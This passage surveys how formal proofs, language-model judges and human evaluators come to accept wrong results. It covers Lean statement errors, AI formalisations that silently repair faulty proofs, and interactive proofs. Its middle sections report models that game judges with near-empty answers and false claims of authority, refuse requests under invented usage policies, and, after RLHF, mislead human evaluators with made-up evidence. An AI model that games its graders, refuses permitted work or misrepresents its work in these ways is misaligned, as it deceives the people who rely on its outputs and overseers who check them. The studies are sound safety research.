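Contradictory assumptions make a problem trivial, because anything follows from a contradiction. One early problem in the benchmark CombiBench was about the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest shift after which the sequence repeats. The formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period but did not exclude 0, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could solve the problem without the intended mathematics.

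Other formal statements leave out part of the task. One included only the proof of an inequality, although the original problem also required finding when the two sides are equal. Sometimes the original problem is itself wrong, and translating it into Lean can't fix it. A problem in ProverBench concerns the equation $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$. With $u = y - 2x$, its solutions satisfy $u + x\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n$, but the problem has $u$ and $x$ swapped. For $n = 1$, the swapped version gives $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40.

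Errors in the problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. A prover gains an easy point when a statement is too weak and loses a point when a statement is false, because it cannot prove a false statement without cheating. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects when they retested provers on corrected problems.

### Large theorems need large definitions

The AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026 shows another kind of mismatch. The release contained 722 papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

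OpenAI never said that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who sees a paper next to a Lean file that compiles could easily assume that Lean has checked the paper's main theorem.

Even when the right theorem is there, understanding its statement can take a lot of work. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, powers and addition, all of which are in Mathlib. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires much more. A finite group describes a finite set of symmetries, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list that includes several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the *sporadic groups*.

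To state the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the author has to define every group on its list. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Only around 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, because they contain the definitions. By November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

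He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the right group would probably have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false. But the proof doesn't rule out a list that is too long. A definition broad enough to cover groups that don't belong there would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

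### Does a Lean proof show that the paper is right?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced another result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The formal theorem in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. In unbounded space, the theorem rules out only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded. OpenAI published a conventional paper along with the Lean proof.

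In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code proves the theorem but dispute that it confirms the written argument. When an AI turns a written proof into Lean, it usually revises its attempt until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in that process checks that the steps still match the written proof, so if that proof contains a mistake, the AI can get its code accepted by replacing the faulty step.

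In one demonstration, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is incorrect because at $x = 0$ that product is −1, while $p(0)$ is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original proof was right.

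The Navier–Stokes paper has subtler differences from its Lean code. One lemma estimates the size of a function's derivatives. To control the first $m$ derivatives of the output, the paper uses $m + 4$ derivatives of the input:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

Here $N^{-1}$ is the operation that turns the input $F$ into the output, each norm measures the largest value of the derivatives up to the order shown, and $C_m$ is a constant. The estimate in the corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires an assumption about $m + 5$ derivatives, one more than in the paper. The extra derivative is needed because the paper uses an infinite sum of terms like $1/(1+|k|)^3$, while the Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power.

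The Lean proof also gives a different bound on the effect of pressure. Where the paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, which adds a term to the bound.

As with the special-case lemmas in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, neither difference weakens the final theorem, but anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere can't rely on the Lean check for it. The differences also don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim they do. Someone still has to read the paper's proof to judge whether it is correct.

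How much this matters depends on why people want the proof. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use the formal result. Mathematicians usually also want to understand why it is true and reuse the ideas, and few will read millions of lines of Lean to do that. If they accept a faulty explanation because a different argument passed the kernel, they could misunderstand why the theorem is true.

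### Can translation ever be guaranteed?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial $p$, the author defines $m$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r = 1/(m+1)$ and observes that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

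The algebra is trivial, but it only makes sense if $m$ exists. Take $p(n, x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - n$. Every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so no $n$ qualifies and $m$ doesn't exist. A translation into Lean can still pass the kernel, because Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, $m$ is then 0 and $r$ is 1, and the equation holds even though the original definition doesn't give $m$ a value.

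A faithful translator would have to detect this and refuse. But for polynomials with enough variables, no algorithm can always determine whether $m$ exists. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't always do it. It could test each $n$ in turn and stop if it found one for which the equation has no solution, but if every $n$ had a solution, it would run forever. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that no fixed level of such extra computing power is enough for all cases.

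This rules out a translator that always gives the right answer, but a translator could still avoid ever giving a wrong one by accepting only the cases it can settle, as with the programs that halt. Before translating "the smallest number such that", it could require a proof that such a number exists, and report failure if it can't find one. A careful human author should do the same. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a good translator must sometimes refuse, and they describe building one as an open problem.

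The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In the spring of 2026, a group at Meta announced that its AI had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The project, which Hales lists among the year's milestones, produced 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who looked at the results, examined a book for which the group said it had formalised 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

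Meta's team had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. The case shows that tens of thousands of accepted declarations are weak evidence of a good translation. It involves one group's project, and McCarthy's comment concerns one book, so it doesn't show how often AI translations fail in general.

Translators also need harder tests. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, note that researchers usually evaluate them on well-written proofs from selected collections, and argue that they should stay faithful to less tidy proofs as well. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra failed on the polynomial when it silently corrected the factorisation, even though its proof was valid.

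### What to ask when a result was "checked in Lean"

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before relying on such a claim, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Artificial Wasteland asked these questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others listed an axiom that their web pages had left out. Thirteen of the website's descriptions, half of the total, claimed more than the corresponding file proved. The site has since corrected all of these problems. The collection is small, but it shows that a file can pass every kernel while its description overstates what was proved.

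Computers can answer most of the last three questions. To answer the first, a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean usually has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which can take a long time. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Test lemmas can make this job easier. These are small facts that should be true if the definitions are right, like the first few terms that AlphaProof Nexus had to prove for each integer sequence. For a sporadic group, an author could prove that the definition gives a group of the known size. For Goldbach's conjecture, a test with the number 20 was enough. Proving that a theorem's assumptions can all be true together also helps, and would have exposed the problem about periods. A definition can pass many tests and still be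 wrong, but each test rules out some possible errors.

*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the formal statement from proving it. A language model compares each formal statement with the source and sends it back for another draft if the two don't match. Once the model approves a statement, the system locks it before another part of the system looks for a proof. This stops the prover from changing the theorem, but the model can still approve a wrong statement, which is then locked in as well.

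Authors can also state more clearly what they have proved. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, another project on the Navier–Stokes equations, reports that its four main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. It explicitly makes no claim that the solutions are unique, or that they are smooth beyond certain basic properties. A reader can compare that description with the four formal statements without guessing which parts of a longer paper the kernel has checked.

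## How do language-model and human judges come to accept wrong answers?

Few questions people ask an AI have a formal statement that Lean could check, so a language model or a person usually has to judge the answers. The judge can accept a wrong answer by chance, because someone searched through many answers for the one the judge rated highest, or because training taught a model to write answers that the judge accepts even when they are wrong.

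### What a judge's approval is worth

If a generator is right with probability $p$ and a judge has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of accepted answers that are right is, as before,

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers ($t$) and 5% of wrong ones ($f$), and the generator is right 10% of the time, the judge accepts 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones out of every 1,000. About 68% of the accepted answers are then right. On harder questions, where the generator is right only 1% of the time, about 16% of the accepted answers are right.

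One response is to keep drawing answers until the judge accepts one. This makes it more likely that the user gets an answer, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right, because every new draw has the same odds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a user who allows up to $N$ draws ends up with a right answer. If $s = pt + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the judge accepts any one draw, it is

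$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

For the harder questions, with $p$ = 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Draws allowed | Chance that at least one draw is right | Chance that the user gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16% |

After 1,000 draws, at least one answer is almost certainly right, but the judge will usually have accepted a wrong one. Something similar happens with real models. Given thousands of attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of competition maths problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

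Resampling can make accepted answers less reliable when some questions are harder than others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with easy and hard tasks. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same judge as before. If it gets one attempt at each question, about 87% of the accepted answers are right. If it keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, that falls to 56%, because the hard questions then supply half of the accepted answers instead of about a tenth.

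*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that when developers train a model on its own accepted answers, drawing many samples makes flawed solutions more likely to end up in the training data, even if such solutions rarely pass the verifier.

### Asking more judges

When a judge checks the same answer several times, rather than checking newly drawn answers, a majority vote strengthens whichever verdict the judge already tends to give. Suppose the checks are independent. If the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of nine checks will accept it only about 10% of the time. But if the judge accepts it 70% of the time, a majority of nine will accept it about 90% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore warns that repeated agreement doesn't establish that a learned judge is sound.

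Iyengar measured how often most judges accept the same wrong answer, using verdicts from eight language models on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to 500 maths problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge picked at random accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. A majority vote over nine such verdicts accepted 53% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. With the eight extra verdicts, the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

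Extra verdicts helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A majority vote of nine verdicts accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did, and slightly more right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points. Developers can't know in advance whether extra verdicts will help, so they need to test them on some questions with known answers.

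The rate $f$ also depends on which generator wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that language models miss more of a strong generator's errors than a weak one's, and so do fixed software tests. Iyengar compared a basic set of tests for programming problems with a more thorough set. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

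GPT-4o's accepted programs are still no less reliable overall, because it writes fewer wrong ones. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, compared with 88% of Vicuna's. But a developer who switches to a stronger generator needs a new estimate of $f$.

### Picking the highest score

In best-of-N sampling, the judge gives every candidate a score and the user takes the highest. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much is lost when the scores are imperfect. Let $G$ be a candidate's true quality and $P$ its score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

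$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of the quality that the judge can't see. Picking the highest $P$ doesn't favour high or low values of $Z$, so on average $Z$ contributes nothing. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore

$$E[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\, E[\max P].$$

A perfect judge has $\rho$ = 1, so an imperfect one gets a fraction $\rho$ of the perfect judge's gain. With 100 candidates, a perfect judge's choice is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a random candidate, while the choice of a judge with $\rho$ = 0.5 is 1.25 better. The weaker judge needs nearly 600 candidates to match the gain a perfect judge gets from 10.

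More candidates always help in this model, if only slowly. That stops being true when the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues analyse scores that equal the true quality plus a random error. Suppose right answers have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0, and 10% of the answers are right. As the number of candidates grows, the share of chosen answers that are right depends on how the errors are distributed:

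- With normal errors, it keeps rising towards 100%.
- With Laplace errors, which produce more extreme values, it levels off. If the errors have a scale of 1, it levels off at about 23%.
- With still heavier tails, it rises at first and then falls back to 10%, no better than picking at random.

A wrong answer needs an error larger by 1 to get the same score as a right answer. Under a normal distribution, the larger error is much less likely when the errors are very large, and the difference grows with the score. Under this Laplace distribution, the larger error is always 2.7 times less likely. With very heavy tails, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality.

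Best-of-N can also do worse than picking an answer at random. If the judge's errors vary most on the worst answers, the highest scores will tend to go to bad answers, even if the errors are normally distributed.

### What happens with real judges

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained models to maximise the score of a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reddy M and Karmakar recount that the score kept rising while the true quality peaked and then fell. In more recent tests, this happened with some judges and tasks but not others.

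Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, having each model pick the best of up to 32 candidate answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model's accuracy peaked with two candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others did worse than random selection with any number of candidates. The largest loss was 17 points. A problem confined to the top 1% of scores would barely show up with 32 candidates, so the other combinations could still fail in a larger search.

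Reddy M and Karmakar tested language models as judges of computer programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and two judges scored them without running them. The researchers then ran each program's tests and compared each judge's choice with the best candidate.

When the weaker judge, Haiku 4.5 itself, chose between two programs, it achieved on average 84% of what a perfect judge would have. With 32 programs, this fell to 73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. A falling share means that the judge didn't take full advantage of the extra candidates, not that the programs it chose got worse.

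On 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, the weaker judge gave a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 to a program that passed no more than a fifth of its tests. None of the candidates had been written to mislead the judge. The researchers also asked a model to write subtly wrong programs, but most of those worked, so that part of the experiment doesn't show how well the judges resist deliberate deception.

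### Training a model to please a judge

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, but reinforcement learning can train it to regularly produce the kind of wrong answer that a judge accepts only by a rare mistake. The same can happen with a flaw in a proof checker.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using instructions that have no single right answer. They treated the scores of a fairly strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

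Some of the judges gave a score straight away. As in Gao's experiments, models trained on those scores got ever higher scores from their own judge but eventually got lower ones from gpt-oss-120b. Other judges reasoned in writing before scoring. Models trained with these judges also got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which looked like a success until the researchers read the answers.

Llama-3.1-8B learned during training to refuse the user's request by inventing a usage policy that the request broke, then adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. Gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both rated this highly, although GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred Llama-3.1-8B's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

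The researchers had added instructions to the judges' prompt to prevent this sort of manipulation. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the difference between the two kinds of judge, because after training both agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on normal answers. The experiment also shows that a stronger judge is a risky final measure of success, because a trick learned from a weak judge can fool the stronger one too.

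### Nearly empty answers

Judges can also fail in much simpler ways, such as accepting an answer that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words that introduced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these answers even though it had been given the correct answer.

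The researchers then tested various judges with ten nearly empty answers, including punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any single answer on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
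| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |

The cause isn't certain, but a judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference, and report that match instead of grading the answer it was given. When the researchers removed the question and left only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting wrong answers on school maths problems fell from 88% to zero. Such a mix-up would also help explain why Qwen2.5-72B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Removing the question helped much less on general reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 62% to 50%.

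Having the judge reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. This combination reduced Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

Some newer judges accept these answers much less often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two models released in 2026 on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted 13 of the kinds on at most 3.2% of problems, but it accepted the remaining kind, a single symbol, on 85%. The prompt in these tests left out the question, which may explain part of the improvement.

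### Which loophole will a model find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that no model exploits. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that often accepted empty answers, but the model didn't learn to give them. When they replaced that judge with a more accurate one built from it, the model learned to exploit the new judge.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by considering how reinforcement learning works. Training can only reinforce a trick if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. They call the model's rate of trying it the *propensity*, and multiply this by the judge's false-positive rate to get the *exposure*:

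$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

They predicted that a model would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure. In their experiments, the model answered 32 maths problems eight times each at every training step, so the expected number of rewards per step was the exposure multiplied by 256.

In one run, for example, the starting model claimed special authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. The model declared its answer correct with an empty explanation 0.6% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 90% of problems. The first trick would earn about 3.3 rewards per step and the second about 1.4. The model exploited the first, although the second fooled the judge more often when tried.

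The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never used such tricks on its own, with only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems fitting any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with tricks. They made three versions of the model, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

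The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the model.
- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used models without planted patterns.

The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program compared each final answer with the reference answer but did not affect training. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that used it and were wrong, but that the judge accepted, had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

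Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it ranked first on neither measure. The number of steps before a pattern took hold roughly halved when its exposure doubled.

In Huang's study, one judge graded ordinary answers with 98% accuracy, but the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The other judge was 93% accurate but less often accepted wrong answers that used two common tricks, and the model exploited it in only one of three runs.

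The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two patterns, making up 3–3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors led to different predictions. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four, they blocked one pattern by rule, and predictions of the winner based on exposure were correct in three.

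Exposure predicts only which trick takes over first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the judge accepted the other pattern more often, so that pattern later took over. Once nearly every answer uses a trick, the model gains most from the one the judge accepts most often.

### Why only hard problems led to cheating

All 12 cases of exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the judges accepted about 15% of the planted tricks on both kinds of problem, so they weren't any easier to fool on the hard ones.

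The difference comes largely from how the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scales rewards. It compares the eight answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer gets a normalised reward of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer in the group that the judge accepts, so $q$ = 1/8 and the normalised reward is $\sqrt{6.125}$, or about 2.47. On an easy problem, the judge might accept the trick along with five honest answers, so $q$ = 3/4 and the normalised reward is only about 0.54. The same trick therefore has 4.6 times as much influence when the problem is hard. Using the average acceptance rates of the exploitable judges, Lyu and colleagues estimate a typical ratio of about 2.6.

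On easy problems, the judge also accepts many honest answers, so training may not favor a trick even if it often fools the judge. If the judge accepts 65% of all answers but only 60% of those that use the trick, training will on average make the trick less common. On hard problems, where the judge accepts only about 20% of answers, answers that use the same trick are accepted far more often than average, so training will tend to make the trick more common.

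These results come from one small model, 300 training steps and maths problems with whole-number answers. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. A bigger limitation is that the patterns were planted. In most runs they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and none of the three control runs led to exploitation. But models can also discover tricks that nobody planted, as happened in Zhao's collapsed run and in Liu's experiments.

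### People as judges

People can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, and training a language model on their approval can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The main experiment on this question comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people evaluated two models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers. The other model wrote Python programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the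 programs and write their own tests.

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but human evaluators approved of their work more often. Approval rose by 14 percentage points for programs and by 6 to 9 points for answers to questions about passages, depending on the reward model. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46% on programs and, with one of the reward models, from 43% to 59% on answers about passages, which is worse than chance.

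Much of this came from wrong answers becoming more convincing. When the model was wrong about a passage, evaluators accepted its answer 41% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to cherry-pick or make up evidence, and to give consistent arguments for false conclusions.

The human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

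With more time, evaluators would probably have caught more of these mistakes. The models were also small, and today's models are right much more often. But better models can produce work that takes longer to check, so evaluators may face the same time pressure on harder material.

Later evidence shows that people and good AI judges agree closely on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues had five researchers grade 500 answers in maths, science and other subjects. The graders could look up facts but not use language models. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet GPT-4o accepted some nearly empty answers more than half the time, which no careful person would do. Agreement with people on a random sample is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will treat answers that a search or training run has selected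 to win the judge's approval.

### Reducing the errors

A simple defence is to train the judge on bad answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 graded answers and trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. Its average false-positive rate on the ten nearly empty answers was 0.1%, although none of them was in the training data. It graded ordinary answers about as well as before.

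The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an average rate of 13%, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work against more elaborate tricks, such as the invented usage policies.

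Reference answers help judges, but the judges that accepted nearly empty answers already had reference answers. Developers can instead use a fixed program to compare the final answer with the reference. Such a program won't accept a stock phrase as a number, but it rejects many correct answers written in an unexpected form. On one benchmark of answer checking, Zhao's trained judge was 94% accurate, compared with 67% for a fixed program.

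Judges can also score each step of a solution, which prevents a model from getting full credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Reddy M and Karmakar cite earlier studies in which this worked better on hard maths than scoring only the result. However, Gui and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which step-level judges still gave high scores to fluent steps that researchers had corrupted.

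Step-level scoring also makes the judge's wrongful rejections add up. Suppose a judge passes 98% of correct steps and 30% of flawed ones, and its errors are independent. It will accept a solution with three flawed steps less than 3% of the time, but it will reject about 18% of correct ten-step solutions.

Correcting a judge's average overconfidence is easy, but it doesn't improve best-of-N selection. If every score of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and every 0.8 becomes 0.6, the same candidate still scores highest. Limiting the number of candidates can help. Gui and colleagues used half of each set of questions to find a safe limit and the other half to test it. For the six combinations where high scores were misleading, the limit raised the share of right answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 candidates.

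During training, developers can keep correcting the judge with real results. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to score highly on a fixed reward model for code, and the quality of its programs, measured by running them, fell by 90%. In another experiment, they ran a tenth of the programs and retrained the reward model on the results. The final quality was six times as high as with the fixed reward model. Updating the reward model with a language model's judgments instead, at the same cost, worked less well.

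This approach needs a way to find out which answers are right. Developers can test programs, but the results of a business plan or an alignment proposal may take years to arrive, and some may never be clear.

Developers can use exposure to look for problems before training starts. They can test a judge on a set of known tricks to find its false-positive rates, and sample the starting model to see how often it uses them. Lyu and colleagues' audits took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 175 for the main training runs.

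Fixing only the loophole that looks most dangerous isn't enough. When the researchers blocked the trick that had won in an earlier run, the model found another within 10 or 20 extra training steps. An audit also covers only the tricks someone thought to include. For example, a list of empty answers and false claims of authority would have missed an invented usage policy.

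## Can a weak verifier test a stronger prover by questioning it?

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier asks a prover random questions and accepts the prover's claim only if the answers pass its checks. This can protect the verifier against tricks that nobody has thought of, even if the prover has far more computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and AI researchers have since tried to get similar guarantees from neural networks.

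### Telling two graphs apart

A *graph* is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is a short certificate that they are isomorphic. Showing that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is harder, because every relabelling has to fail, and a graph with 100 points has about $10^{158}$ of them.

With a powerful prover's help, a verifier can check this claim without trying any of them:

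1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but the prover can always tell them apart after the scrambling because only the hexagon is in one piece. If both graphs are hexagons with different labels, the scrambled hexagon is equally likely to have come from either. A lying prover then has to guess the coin flip, however much computing power it has, and passes each round with probability 1/2. It passes 20 rounds in a row with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

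The verifier must flip a new coin each round and keep the result secret, since a prover who saw it could answer correctly every time. Repetition works better here than it did with the language-model judges, which often accepted the same wrong answer repeatedly, because the limit of 1/2 applies in every round and to every prover.

### What interaction makes checkable

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved one of the best-known theorems in computer science:

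$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}.$$

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. The two classes are equal, and they include everything in NP and co-NP, so an interactive proof can in principle show that a program has no flaw on any of its $2^{128}$ inputs.

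Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking how many solutions a logical formula has. Take the formula "$a$ or $b$", which is true for three of the four combinations of values. The verifier rewrites it as a polynomial,

$$f(a, b) = a + b - ab,$$

which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The number of solutions is the sum of $f$ over the four combinations.

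Suppose the prover claims there are only two solutions. The verifier asks for the polynomial $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1)$ and checks that $g(0) + g(1)$ equals the claimed total. The true polynomial is $x + 1$, which gives 3, so to pass this check the prover has to send a false one, such as $2x$. The verifier then picks a random value of $x$ and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. Both sides keep only remainders after dividing by a large prime. If that prime is about a million, $x$ has about a million possible values, and $2x$ and $x + 1$ agree only at $x = 1$. The prover therefore almost certainly has to defend another false claim, about a sum with one variable fewer. When no variables are left, the verifier calculates $f$ itself and finds that the claim is false.

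A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations, but this procedure takes only 100 rounds. It can also confirm that a formula has no solution, because the total is then zero.

Paradise says the theorem lets an efficient verifier trust a more powerful machine on almost any problem one could hope to solve. But the theorem applies only to claims with a precise mathematical meaning, and an honest prover may need an impossible amount of computation. It also doesn't establish whether a neural network can learn either role.

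### When the verifier is a neural network

In a classical interactive proof, a person designs the verifier and proves that it is sound. Nobody knows how to do that for a question like whether a program does what the customer wanted. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed *prover-verifier games*, in which both sides are neural networks that learn by playing. The prover is trained to send messages that convince the verifier the answer is yes, whether or not it is, and the verifier is trained to reach the correct verdict. They hope the verifier learns to accept only messages that a prover can't produce for a false claim.

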